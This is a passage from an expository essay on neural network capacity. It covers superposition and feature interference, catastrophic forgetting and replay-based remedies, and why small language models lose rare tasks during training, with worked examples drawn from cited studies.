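Features overlap less in a wider layer, so part of the advantage of large models may come from reduced interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this idea in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a version of the toy network in which some features appeared more often than others. They controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting how strongly training shrank the weights. When there was little superposition, the network represented only the most frequent features, and most of its error came from the ones it left out. The network represented every feature when superposition was strong, and its error came from overlaps. That error fell in proportion to 1/m, where m is the layer's width, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

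They then examined four families of language models with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. In its last step, a language model uses one direction for each token in its vocabulary, so it often fits more than 50,000 directions into a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. The part of the models' prediction error that depended on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the 1/m of the toy network.

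Random directions would also give 1/m, so the measured overlaps alone don't prove that interference causes the errors. Larger models also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved their toy model rigorously. They expect width to matter less above 70 billion parameters, where models have mostly grown deeper. Still, the results fit the capacity argument better than the Hopfield network does, because they come partly from models that people use. Doubling the width halves the squared overlap, but the interference doesn't disappear at any width.

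Interference affects rare features more than frequent ones. In the toy networks, frequent features had nearly perpendicular directions, while rare ones overlapped more. The same competition for limited network width may explain why small language models fail to retain rare tasks.

### Why overlap need not mean confusion

Two directions can overlap without confusion between the features. Suppose that in a layer with two dimensions, "pedestrian" has the direction (1, 0) and "tree" has (0.6, 0.8), an overlap of 0.6, as in the Hopfield example. If the next layer detects pedestrians by measuring along the pedestrian direction, a tree scores 0.6. If it uses the weights (1, −0.75) instead, a pedestrian still scores 1 and a tree scores 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy". To avoid confusion,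 the weights that read one feature need to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the others.

Interference can vanish completely in this way only if there are no more features than dimensions. Garg and colleagues calculated how wide a layer must be to keep interference small when there are more. If at most k features are present at once, the necessary width grows roughly with k² but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Adding features therefore requires little extra width, while doubling the number present at once requires about four times the width. More elaborate decoding, which searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activity, needs a width that grows only in proportion to k, but a layer cannot do such a search in one step.

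A network needs more room to use features than to store them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only has to hold the answers.

Training also arranges the directions to suit the data, whereas a Hopfield network stores its patterns as given. In the experiments by Elhage and colleagues, features that often occurred together got perpendicular directions where there was room, and features that never occurred together got opposite ones. One number can then represent two features, for example with positive values for pedestrians and negative values for trees. As Shi and colleagues explain, a ReLU can read both almost perfectly if both are rare. But when a pedestrian stands in front of a tree, the +1 and −1 cancel, and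 the network detects neither. Image networks usually keep separate numbers for different parts of the picture, which limits the problem. Only tests on real detectors can show whether this mistake happens in cars.

When correlated features don't fit, the toy networks sometimes merge them into one direction and lose the difference between them. But correlation can also make overlap useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks on records of which words occur together in internet text. The networks gave related words overlapping directions, so that the presence of one helped in detecting the others, while the ReLU still prevented false positives.

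Overlap in a trained network may reflect similarity rather than a lack of space. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which a model's features overlap because the concepts they represent are related. In its example, features of a hand game overlap with each other, and so do features of a coin, but the two groups don't. If a perception network's directions for pedestrians and trees overlap, the cause may be that both are tall and upright.

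*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives some evidence of how much overlap between features reduces accuracy in image classifiers. It reports results for ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the ten classes of CIFAR10 at several levels of compression. Mean interference rose from 0.12 at the mildest level to 0.60 at the most severe, while accuracy fell from 97.2% to 94.5%. At the second most severe level, interference was 0.47, but accuracy was still 96.6%. The same pairs of classes were hard to tell apart across training runs, and the arrangement of feature directions reflected which pairs were hard.

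That decline is gradual, and superposition doesn't imply a collapse like a Hopfield network's. A Hopfield network collapses because wrong units repeatedly feed back into the sums of all the others, causing more errors. In most image networks, each layer passes its result to the next, so an error can spread forwards but doesn't return to corrupt the features it came from.

By contrast, McClelland's *Resource Requirements of Standard and Programmable Nets* analyses an older memory model without such feedback, in which 1,000 input units link to 1,000 output units through connections that are either on or off. If each pair uses ten random input units and ten random output units, the network can store about 7,000 pairs before recall produces more than one false output unit on average. If each pair had its own input unit, the network could store only 1,000. By the same formula, 10,000 pairs would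 produce about ten false units per recall, alongside the ten correct ones, which always come on. McClelland regarded the efficiency of random patterns as a lower limit, since networks with several layers can often learn better codes.

Single features can still vanish abruptly. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features in the pentagon rarer than the rest. At first its neighbours moved closer and took some of its space. Once it appeared about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best arrangement switched to two pairs of opposite directions, which left the rare feature with no direction and the other four with no loss.

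## Forgetting an earlier task, with and without spare capacity

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network one list of word pairs and then a second list, and the network lost nearly all of the first. They called the loss catastrophic because people forget far less in the same situation. The network had room for both lists, since it learned both when training alternated between them. Researchers have since seen the same kind of forgetting in many networks with spare capacity. They have also trained small language models until the models couldn't learn anything new without losing something old.

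### Two lists of word pairs

McCloskey and Cohen modelled an experiment that the psychologists Barnes and Underwood had run on people thirty years earlier. *APECS* (McLaren, 1993) reports that volunteers learned eight pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, until they could give the right adjective for every syllable. They then learned a second list, which paired the same syllables with new adjectives. Once they had more than 90% of the second list right, they could still recall about half of the first. Control groups suggested that learning the second list, rather than the passage of time alone, caused the forgetting.

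Each input to the network specified a syllable and which of the two lists it came from. A layer of hidden units connected these inputs to outputs for the adjectives. After training on the first list, the input "list 1, dax" produced "regal". After training on the second list, which paired dax with "keen", even "list 1, dax" produced "keen". Minimal training on the second list was enough to destroy nearly everything the network had learned from the first. McCloskey and Cohen got the same result when they represented each word with many units instead of one. Changing the number of hidden units didn't solve the problem either.

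### How new training undoes old learning

Researchers knew that training on a new task would do some damage to an old one, but they expected it to be mild. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the effects of the many small weight changes for a new task on earlier tasks might mostly cancel out.

A simplified version of the word-list network shows where this goes wrong. Leave out the hidden units and connect each of the ten inputs (two lists and eight syllables) directly to each of the sixteen adjectives. An adjective's score is the sum of the weights from the inputs that are on. For each example, the gradient update is

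change in weight = learning rate × (target − score) × input,

where the learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. An input that is off has the value 0, so its weights stay as they are.

All weights start at zero. Training on list 1 continues until "regal" scores 1 for dax and 0 for the other seven syllables. Training on list 2 then continues until "regal" scores 0 for every syllable, because "regal" is never the right answer in list 2. The weights leading to "regal" end up as follows.

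| Weight to "regal" from | After list 1 | After list 2 |
|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| List 2 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Dax | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Each other syllable | −0.11 | 0.01 |

After list 1, most of the score for "regal" comes from dax. The list input can't contribute much, because it is also on for the seven syllables that should not produce "regal".

The first time the network sees "list 2, dax", "regal" scores 0.89 when it should score 0. The update lowers the two weights from the active inputs, list 2 and dax. When another syllable from list 2 comes up, "regal" scores slightly below 0, and the update raises the list 2 weight again. These changes cancel out, much as Hinton and colleagues had hoped, and the list 2 weight finishes close to where it began. But the weight from dax changes only when dax is on, and in list 2 "regal" is always the wrong answer for dax. Nothing pushes the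 weight back up, so it falls almost to zero. Meanwhile, the weight from dax to "keen" rises to 0.89.

For "list 1, dax", the network now gives "regal" 0.11 + 0.01 = 0.12 and "keen" 0.89. The other seven adjectives from list 1 also score 0.12, so the network has lost all information about which one belonged to dax. The training program never measured the error on list 1 during list 2, so nothing in the training preserved those weights.

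If the same network trains on both lists alternately, "regal" scores 0.56 and "keen" 0.44 for "list 1, dax", and the scores swap for "list 2, dax". The right adjective scores higher on both lists with the same 160 weights. The margins are narrow because a network without hidden units can only add up the evidence from the list and the syllable. A hidden unit that comes on only when list 1 and dax are both present removes this limit.

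McLaren built a training method around such units. It picks one or a few hidden units to link each combination of syllable and list to its adjective. If the syllable later appears with the other list, the method mostly raises the thresholds of those units, which switches them off but leaves their connections to the adjective in place. With eight pairs per list, the network learned one list after the other and still gave every answer to within 0.1 of its target. Ordinary gradient updates had destroyed the network's memory of the first list under the same procedure, so the forgetting depended on how the training program changed the weights. However, a method that sets aside a unit for each arbitrary pair will run out of units if it is given enough lists.

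### Joint training as a control

McCloskey and Cohen's network reached 100% on both lists when training alternated between them. By the joint-training test, it had enough capacity for both lists, and the order of training caused the forgetting.

A defender of the capacity argument could reply that a network needs more capacity to learn tasks one after another than to learn them together. Joint training can search for a compact solution that suits both tasks. Sequential training fits the network to the first task before introducing the second, so the network may need extra units to learn the second task without disrupting what it learned for the first.

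*One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* gives this reply some support. It describes networks with 0.5, 1, 10 and 100 times the number of hidden units they needed to memorize a dataset. Each dataset had only ten examples of five numbers each, and the targets combined a general rule with random noise, so a network had to learn both the rule and individual exceptions. Each network trained on one set of targets until its error stopped falling, then trained on a second set. Over 100 runs, the networks with 10 or 100 times the necessary units retained both the rule and the exceptions better than the smaller ones.

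Of the smaller networks, one had half the necessary units and could not memorize even the first set, while another had exactly enough for the first set and none to spare for the second. Both would probably have struggled with joint training too, so their forgetting fits the capacity argument. The larger networks are more informative, because the benefit came from having many times more units than the task required. Learning a set of tasks in sequence may therefore require much more capacity than the minimum those tasks need.

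### An idle unit that training leaves unused

Spare units help only if training uses them for the new task, and how much it uses them depends on how similar the tasks are. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied this in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022). They trained a "student" network to copy two "teacher" networks, one after the other. Each teacher had one hidden unit with fixed random weights. The student had two hidden units and a separate set of output weights for each teacher, so it could copy both perfectly.

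The overlap between the two teachers' weights ranged from 0 for unrelated teachers to 1 for identical ones. The student forgot the most when the overlap was intermediate.

By the end of the first task, one of the student's hidden units matched the first teacher and the other was almost inactive. The best way to learn the second task would have been to train the inactive unit and leave the first alone. Gradient updates nearly did this when the teachers were unrelated, because the first unit was of little use for the second task. When the teachers were identical, the first unit already gave the right answers. It shifted briefly at the start of the second task, then went back.

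At intermediate overlap, the first unit partly suited the new task. The updates turned it towards the second teacher and used the idle unit to make up the difference, so the first unit no longer matched the first teacher. As the tasks became more similar, the updates pulled more strongly on the first unit, but each change did less harm to the old task. At intermediate overlap, the pull was already strong and the changes were still harmful.

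Lee and colleagues found supporting evidence in image networks, using a second task that blended the first dataset with another in varying proportions. In the Hopfield network, by contrast, confusion between two patterns grew steadily as they became more alike. The student forgot the most when it had an entire hidden unit available, so a shortage of units can't explain this forgetting. Pedestrians and trees are partly similar in this sense, but Lee and colleagues compared whole tasks, whereas a car's network normally learns both classes within one task.

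Lee and colleagues also found that interleaving old and new data worked very well when tasks were unrelated or nearly identical. At intermediate similarity, it could do worse than methods that discourage changes to the weights most important for the old task, a problem they call "catastrophic slowing". Ending a joint training run too soon could therefore make a network seem to lack capacity when it only needed more time.

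### Replay without the old data

Joint training requires the old data, which may be huge, private or lost. A language model can instead generate text similar to what it learned from. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) used such text for replay in *Forgetting in Language Models*, then looked for the conditions under which replay fails.

They treat forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on old data. If the outputs stay the same, so does the model's performance on anything that depends on them. During training on the new task, they therefore minimize

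total loss = loss on new data + λ × replay loss.

A loss measures the error that training is meant to reduce. The loss on the new data is the usual one for language models, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. λ sets how strongly training preserves the old outputs.

The replay loss can take the same form, applied to old or self-generated text. Marek and colleagues usually got better results with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from those of a frozen copy of the old one:

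KL = sum over all possible next tokens of p_old × log(p_old / p_new).

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the old model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the new model gives the same probabilities, the penalty is zero. If it gives 0.5 to each, the penalty with base-2 logarithms is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits. If it reverses the original probabilities, the penalty rises to 1.2 bits.

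When the old model generates the replay text, the two versions of the replay loss, the ordinary loss and the KL penalty, push the weights in the same direction on average. The KL penalty's updates are less noisy because it uses the old model's probabilities for all possible tokens, while the ordinary loss uses only the token the old model produced.

Marek and colleagues' simplest test used a transformer with 2 million parameters. It learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing their digits, sorting the digits, and adding modulo 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits of the sum. With standard training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as the model learned the next. In the replay version, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and had it generate examples of the earlier ones. This eliminated the forgetting without storing any examples from the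 original data. Since a network of this size could do all four tasks, the collapse under standard training can't have come from a lack of capacity.

Replay also worked in a more realistic setting. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general educational text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. Standard fine-tuning improved its predictions of mathematical text but worsened its predictions of general text. The model forgot least with the KL penalty, whether the replay text came from the original data or from the model itself. They also tried LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The model learned less mathematics with LoRA than with standard fine-tuning and forgot more, so a model that learns less of a new task does not necessarily keep more of the old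 one.

Marek and colleagues ran their largest test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model of about one billion parameters already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. They didn't have Meta's training data, and it was not obvious which prompts would cover everything the model had learned. So they gave the model only the marker that begins a text, and it produced passages like those from its original training, including a medical abstract, an essay on Cinderella and a piece of Python code. A KL penalty on this text removed almost all the forgetting.

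Public training data from another model, OLMo 3, worked equally well with the KL penalty, but with the ordinary next-token loss it made forgetting worse than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss made the model learn the substitute text as new material, whereas the KL penalty only trained it to keep its existing predictions for that text.

### Two small models learn Spanish

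Replay worked less well when Marek and colleagues trained a model close to its capacity limit. They trained transformers with 6 million parameters on different amounts of text. One received about 120 million tokens, or 20 per parameter, which is close to the amount that makes the best use of a given computing budget. Another received 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter. Developers often train small models for much longer than the computing budget alone would justify, because small models are cheap to run, and some have received up to 60,000 tokens per parameter.

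Marek and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on Spanish, with a KL penalty on self-generated text to limit forgetting. The briefly trained model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. For that model, raising the penalty weight λ preserved English but held back Spanish, and lowering it did the reverse.

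A second experiment supports the view that limited capacity caused the trade-off. Marek and colleagues trained models of this size from scratch on mixtures of English and Spanish until they stopped improving, varying the share of Spanish. No mixture gave a low error on both languages at once. Neither language came first, so training order cannot explain this result. In the earlier joint-training control, by contrast, the word-list network could learn both lists when it saw them together.

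The same pattern held over a range of training lengths and sizes. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned each model until it reached a fixed target error on Spanish or had gone through the data 100 times.

| Protection of old outputs | Larger or briefly trained models | Small or heavily trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Reached the target but forgot a lot | Reached the target but forgot a lot |
| Strong | Reached the target with less forgetting | Forgot less but failed to reach the target |

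Marek and colleagues wanted to vary how much spare capacity a model had left. In one set of comparisons, they kept the size at 6 million parameters and varied the amount of pretraining, the first long round of training on general text. In another, they varied the size and stopped pretraining when each model reached the same error. The larger models in this second set forgot less, but they also reached that error after less training, so the comparisons changed both size and training length. Both affect spare capacity, but neither measures it directly.

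They acknowledge that size and pretraining error are only stand-ins for the amount of information in a model. The distinction matters because, at the figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter from Morris and colleagues, a model with 6 million parameters can hold about 22 million bits, or less than a fifth of a bit for each of the 120 million tokens in the shorter run. Even the briefly trained model had therefore seen far more text than it could store word for word. Its spare capacity was probably room to find shorter descriptions of what both languages have in common and to drop unimportant details of individual texts, since it can't have been empty storage.

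In a further experiment by Marek and colleagues, adding replay reduced forgetting far more than enlarging the model did. They trained models of many sizes on general text, fine-tuned them on mathematics to the same error, and calculated how much of the original training the forgetting had effectively undone. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones at the same starting error, with or without replay.

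The learning rate also affected forgetting, even when the size and the error on both languages were the same. Models with 6 million parameters forgot less when pretrained with a high learning rate and fine-tuned with a low one. Very small steps reduce forgetting but take longer, and below some size, reducing them further doesn't help. With replay, a model can learn quickly from large steps and still forget little. An engineer could easily blame a model's size for forgetting that was caused by too high a learning rate.

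Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and added only one new task. The results from the saturated 6-million-parameter model are good evidence that a full network cannot learn a new task well without getting worse at an earlier one, but they don't show at what point a billion-parameter model becomes full.

### Why large models survive several rounds of training

Developers routinely train large language models in stages, first on general text, then on selected text and examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The stages use very different data, and the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* reasonably points out that this would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. It attributes much of the reduction in forgetting to scale and pretraining. Pretrained models forget less than models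 that start from random weights, and the advantage grows with size. A 1993 conference paper had already reported that training on related tasks beforehand reduces later interference, but for years most research on the subject continued to use small networks and many separate tasks.

The essay doesn't claim that forgetting has gone away, and the success of staged training is only indirect evidence about capacity, because developers also use measures that work against forgetting in models of any size. They blend data from one stage into the next and often use a KL penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the model close to its earlier version. Developers also tend to discard training recipes that don't preserve old skills. According to the essay, methods that update only part of a model should reduce interference, but the LoRA result from Marek and colleagues shows that they don't always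 do so.

Some skills that a network seems to have forgotten may be recoverable. Several studies described in the essay found that after a network stopped performing an old task, its earlier layers still contained information about that task, and the damage was greatest near the output. Retraining only the output layers restored much of the old skill. If a network still contains the information it needs, the new task hasn't displaced it, and a larger network wouldn't address the cause of the failure. The failure still matters in deployment, because a deployed system uses the damaged output layers too.

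Old learning can also get in the way of new learning, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. The network becomes slower or worse at learning new tasks, although it may still perform the old ones. Common training measures, such as gently shrinking the weights or keeping activity within a steady range, can reduce the problem without adding parameters. Failing to learn a new task is therefore no better evidence that a network has run out of capacity than forgetting an old one, unless the network also fails when trained on all the tasks together.

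### Telling the network which task it faces

In the preprint *Context Channel Capacity*, Ran Cheng tested the claim that forgetting depends on the task signal, mainly using handwritten digits split into five tasks of two digits each. Plain sequential training ended with an average accuracy of 18.7%. A HyperNetwork, which generates different weights for each task, reached 98.8% with no measured forgetting. When Cheng deliberately gave the HyperNetwork the wrong task signal, its accuracy dropped by 97.6 percentage points, so it clearly relied on the signal.

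The signal helps because it lets one system keep separate solutions for separate tasks. Supplying it as one more input may not be enough, since McCloskey and Cohen's network had inputs for list 1 and list 2 and forgot anyway. Cheng's broader claim that a method without such a signal must forget as much as possible conflicts with the preprint's own results. Replay had no task signal in this sense and still reached 85.9%, with average forgetting of 12.5%. Another method with a measured signal of zero forgot only 6.1%.

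The preprint also gives a simple argument for a capacity limit that does not depend on the task signal. Suppose a network can hold C bits and must perform K unrelated tasks that each need at least R bits. If K × R is greater than C, the network will do no better than chance on at least one of them. A network that can hold 1 million bits could hold at most 100 unrelated tasks that need 10,000 bits each, whatever the order of training. The limit is much less strict for related tasks, because a shared rule takes up space only once. The four arithmetic and sorting tasks, for example, all used three-digit numbers, and two of them were forms of addition.

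### Separating the two causes

Training order and limited capacity can both contribute to the same loss, and joint training gives a way to separate them. Suppose engineers measure a network's error on the old task at three points: before the new training, after training on new data alone, and after the best joint training they can manage on both. Then

increase in old error = (error after new data alone − error after joint training) + (error after joint training − error before).

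The first bracket is the loss that a better training order could have avoided. The second is the loss on the old task that remains even when the network learns both tasks together. In the word-list experiment, alternating training gave 100% on both lists, so the second bracket was zero and the order of training accounted for the entire loss. In the saturated English–Spanish model, the second bracket was greater than zero. Replay can reduce the first bracket to zero, but not the second, because replay is itself a form of joint training. The engineers must then either choose which task performs worse or use a larger network.

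The size of the second bracket depends on how well the network has to perform the new task, since English would have declined less with a lower target for Spanish. It also includes any failure of the joint training. If the training stopped too early, or ran into the slowing that Lee and colleagues found between partly similar tasks, the engineers would count the resulting loss as a shortage of capacity. To check for this, they can train a larger network on the same mixture for long enough. If it does no better on the old task, a lack of capacity was not the smaller network's problem.

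## Why small language models fail to retain rare tasks

A network can repeatedly lose the same skill during one training run, even when examples of that skill appear throughout the data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang et al., ICML 2026) reports this in small language models. Larger models trained on the same text in the same order learned the rare tasks that the small ones failed to retain. This is the closest modern evidence for the capacity argument, because the models differed in size and not in data. But the small models had far more storage capacity than the tasks needed, so a lack of it can't be the whole explanation.

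### Which features a narrow network keeps

Huang and colleagues started with a toy network that learns many tasks at once. An encoder turns each input, a list of 1,024 numbers, into a shorter list of N numbers, where N is the network's width. All tasks share this encoder, and each has its own decoder, which calculates the task's answers from the N numbers. The training program gives the network each example's task along with the input, so the network cannot fail by mistaking one task for another.

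Each task depends on its own set of input features, and some of them matter more than others. A feature's strength is the error that the network makes on the task if the encoder leaves that feature out. Training minimizes the average error over all examples, so a feature also counts for more if its task comes up often:

utility of a feature = frequency of its task × strength of the feature

average error = sum of the utilities of all features left out.

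An encoder of width N has room for N features, and the best one keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose there are two tasks, a common one with 95% of the examples and a rare one with 5%. In both, feature number j has strength 1/j², so the first has strength 1, the second 1/4, and the third 1/9. As the network gets wider, it adds features from strongest to weakest.

| Width | Feature added | Utility |
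|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95/4 = 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95/9 = 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95/16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95/25 = 0.038 |

A network of width 4 learns only features of the common task. The first feature for the rare task appears at width 5, and the second does not appear until width 10.

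The encoder of the width-4 network could represent the rare task's first feature instead of the common task's fourth. The common task would then lose about 4% of its total strength, and the rare task would gain 61%. Training does not produce this swap because it would raise the average error by 0.059 − 0.05 = 0.009. The average does not weight mistakes by the harm they cause, so a rare example such as a pedestrian in a strange costume has low utility unless engineers give it extra weight.

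The main experiments used 32 tasks, with the frequency of task k proportional to 1/k², so the rarest task supplied only 0.06% of the examples. With the strength of each task's j-th feature proportional to 1/j², the utility rule would give the rarest task no features until the width exceeded 113, although a width of 32 could hold the strongest feature of every task.

Trained networks followed the rule closely. In the simplest version, where each task had one feature, the tenth most common task should need a width of ten under the rule, and the twentieth a width of twenty. The measured widths matched these predictions almost exactly. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills that small ones miss* mentions another version, in which only large enough networks learned tasks that made up 0.25% of the data.

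Frequency alone doesn't determine the order in which networks learn features. When Huang and colleagues made rarer tasks more complex by giving them more relevant features, networks sometimes learned the third feature of the most complex task before the weaker features of more common tasks. Training for ten times as long, up to a million steps, barely changed performance on the tasks that didn't fit in the network, which remained no better than guessing the average answer.

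### How common tasks erase what a rare batch taught

The utility rule predicts which features the best encoder keeps, but it doesn't explain how training reaches that encoder. The rarest of the 32 tasks appears only once in about 1,650 examples, so even a wide network gets nearly all its updates from other tasks.

Those other updates get weaker as the network masters the common tasks. In the toy model, their combined size is at most

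2 × √(highest utility among the common features × error remaining on the common tasks).

The error remaining on the common tasks limits how far their updates can move the encoder. If that error falls to a hundredth of its value, the limit falls to a tenth. A wide network has room for the common features, so it can bring the error close to zero, and the common tasks then hardly move the encoder. In a narrow network, more of the error remains, so when a batch with rare examples turns the encoder slightly towards the rare task, later updates from the common tasks turn it back.

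The smallest case has one unit and two tasks with one feature each. The unit can point at the common task, at the rare task, or somewhere between. If it points almost entirely at the common task, each update on that task multiplies its small tilt towards the rare one by about (1 − 2 × learning rate). With a learning rate of 0.01, 36% of the tilt gained from a rare example remains after 50 common updates, and less than 2% after 200. If the rare task doesn't return until then, the unit has to relearn it almost from scratch. Huang and colleagues call this an "update-and-forget loop". With two units, each learns one task and the loop disappears.

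This is forgetting in the ordinary sense, since the network learned something and then lost it. Comparing the finished model with an earlier version would usually miss it, because the knowledge may last for only a few dozen training steps.

To separate forgetting from rarity, Huang and colleagues held the overall frequency of the rare task fixed and varied the gap between its appearances. They left the task out for a set number of steps, from 64 to 1,280, then put all the missing examples into a single batch. That batch held roughly 20 examples at the shortest gap and roughly 400 at the longest.

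At the end of training, networks of every width performed worse on the rare task when the gaps between its batches were longer, but the decline was far steeper in narrow networks. Measurements during training directly showed that narrow networks learned some of the task from each rare batch and lost nearly all of it before the next, while wide networks retained enough to build on.

The gap experiment changes the number of updates from rare examples as well as the time available for forgetting. One batch with 400 rare examples produces one update, whereas 20 batches with 20 each produce 20. Because the training program capped the size of each update, networks may learn less in total when the gaps are long. That could explain some of the decline at all widths, but not why narrow networks lost what they had just gained while wide ones kept it.

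### Invented tasks hidden in ordinary text

Real language models differ from the toy model in many ways, so Huang and colleagues also trained open OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of general text. Those with at least 20 million parameters all had 16 layers and differed mainly in width.

The experiment used two invented tasks, with examples inserted at the start of some texts to control how often each task appeared. Both tasks use 100 arbitrary words with hidden values from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these words are followed by a third word that indicates whether the first has the lower value. In one example, "resort" and "zebrafish" are followed by "pony", which means yes. In the addition task, the third word is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two words' values, modulo 100.

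Each task has 10,000 possible pairs of words. The models were trained on half of the pairs and tested on the other half, so memorizing the training pairs was not enough. To do well, a model had to learn the hidden order of the words.

Storing the order of 100 words takes very little capacity. There are 100! possible orders, so specifying one takes log₂ 100!, or about 525 bits. The smallest model had about 7 million parameters. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 14 million bits, more than 25,000 times what the order requires.

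The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch down to one in every ten batches. In the comparison task, with 10 to 100 examples per batch, model size affected only how fast the models learned. Small and large models that were equally good at predicting ordinary text were also about equally good at the task. With one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving one after another, each at a different error, while the larger ones kept learning. The larger models also did better on this rare task when Huang and colleagues compared runs that used the same amount of compute, so their advantage did not come merely from more computation during training.

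Only the larger models learned the addition rule, and only when the task was fairly frequent. They memorized the training pairs first and began to answer new pairs correctly much later, a delayed jump in accuracy known as grokking. Huang and colleagues suggest that memorizing can be a step towards learning a rare rule, because a model has to retain single examples long enough to connect them with later ones. Vitaly Feldman had earlier argued on theoretical grounds that memorization helps with rare examples.

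In one model that had learned the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer encoded the hidden order. When the researchers replaced a word's position along this direction with that of another word, the model answered as if the word itself had changed in 96% of cases. Larger models and models that saw the task more often developed this direction faster.

Long gaps between examples also hurt language models. Huang and colleagues inserted one comparison example in every batch, ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to a hundred in every hundredth, so the overall frequency stayed the same. Short gaps made almost no difference, but long gaps raised the models' final error on the task.

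Some of the difference between model sizes may come from saturation. Over 210 billion tokens, the smallest model saw about 30,000 tokens per parameter and the largest about 45. Marek and colleagues found that a model similar in size to the smallest had little spare capacity after 17,000 tokens per parameter. The small OLMo models may therefore have been using up their capacity on general text while they were losing the rare task, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

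### Measuring interference in the updates

If training on ordinary text makes small models forget the rare task, the updates from that text should disturb the weights the task uses. Huang and colleagues tested this in models with 20 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, inserting 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. They focused on the first-layer units that responded most strongly to the task.

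An update is a long list of small changes, one for each weight, so it has a direction. Cosine similarity compares two directions on a scale from −1 to 1:

cosine similarity = (sum of the products of matching entries) / (length of the first list × length of the second).

A value of 1 means two updates push the weights in the same direction, −1 means they push in opposite directions, and 0 means they are perpendicular. A small update perpendicular to the one a task needs barely changes the task's error.

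The researchers used all 10,000 examples to calculate the update that would best reduce the comparison error, and took this as their reference. They then split each batch's update into the part caused by the inserted examples and the part caused by everything else.

In the 1-billion-parameter model, the part of each update caused by ordinary text had an average similarity of 0.00008 to the reference, with a spread of 0.02. It was almost perpendicular to the reference, so it had little effect on the task. When the inserted examples appeared, the similarity of the whole update rose to 0.08, even though each of those batches contained only a hundred three-word examples among at least half a million tokens. The 300-million-parameter model reached 0.04 at the same steps.

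In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity varied widely from batch to batch, even at the steps with inserted examples. Ordinary text alone produced an average similarity of 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, as large as the signal from the task in the largest of the three models.

A positive similarity should help the task, so the average of 0.10 is not in itself evidence of damage. Huang and colleagues attribute it to chance collisions. On that reading, the spread is the useful evidence, because it shows that ordinary text kept moving the weights along the direction that mattered for the comparison task. The measurement shows that the two kinds of data disturbed the same weights in the small model, but the evidence that this erased knowledge comes from the gap experiments and from a separate observation that larger models retained more of their improvement after each set of inserted examples.

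We would expect this difference from the geometry of superposition. The smaller model represents each token with 192 numbers at every layer, while the larger one uses 2,048. Under the 1/√m rule for random directions, typical overlaps would be about 3.3 times as large in the smaller model. The measured spread was 4.5 times as large, but the comparison is rough because trained directions aren't random.

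### Facts that fall below a threshold

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of failure with facts in an independent study, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained Pythia models on web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of its training text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%.

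When biographies made up 20% of the training text, Gu and colleagues trained the model for sixteen times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but it still remembered almost nothing from them. Yet the whole set would take only 15 million bits to store at 47.6 bits per biography, the figure for Allen-Zhu and Li's similar biographies. That is about a ninth of what the model's 70 million parameters could hold at 2 bits each.

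Gu and colleagues compare a model of limited capacity to someone packing a knapsack, who should choose the items worth most for the space they take. Storing one more bit about a biography reduces the average error by an amount that depends on how often the biography appears. For web text, the reduction is large at first but shrinks as the most useful patterns run out. The model should therefore store only web text until another bit of it would reduce the error less than a bit about a biography would. The toy network learned rare tasks one feature at a time because their features differed in strength. The biographies all appeared equally often, so they became worth storing at the same point, which explains the sudden threshold.

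This reasoning may also explain why junk text did less lasting damage in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, where networks nearly recovered after training on each useful fact 1,000 times. Junk with few patterns worth learning should compete less for capacity than web text, which always contains more to learn.

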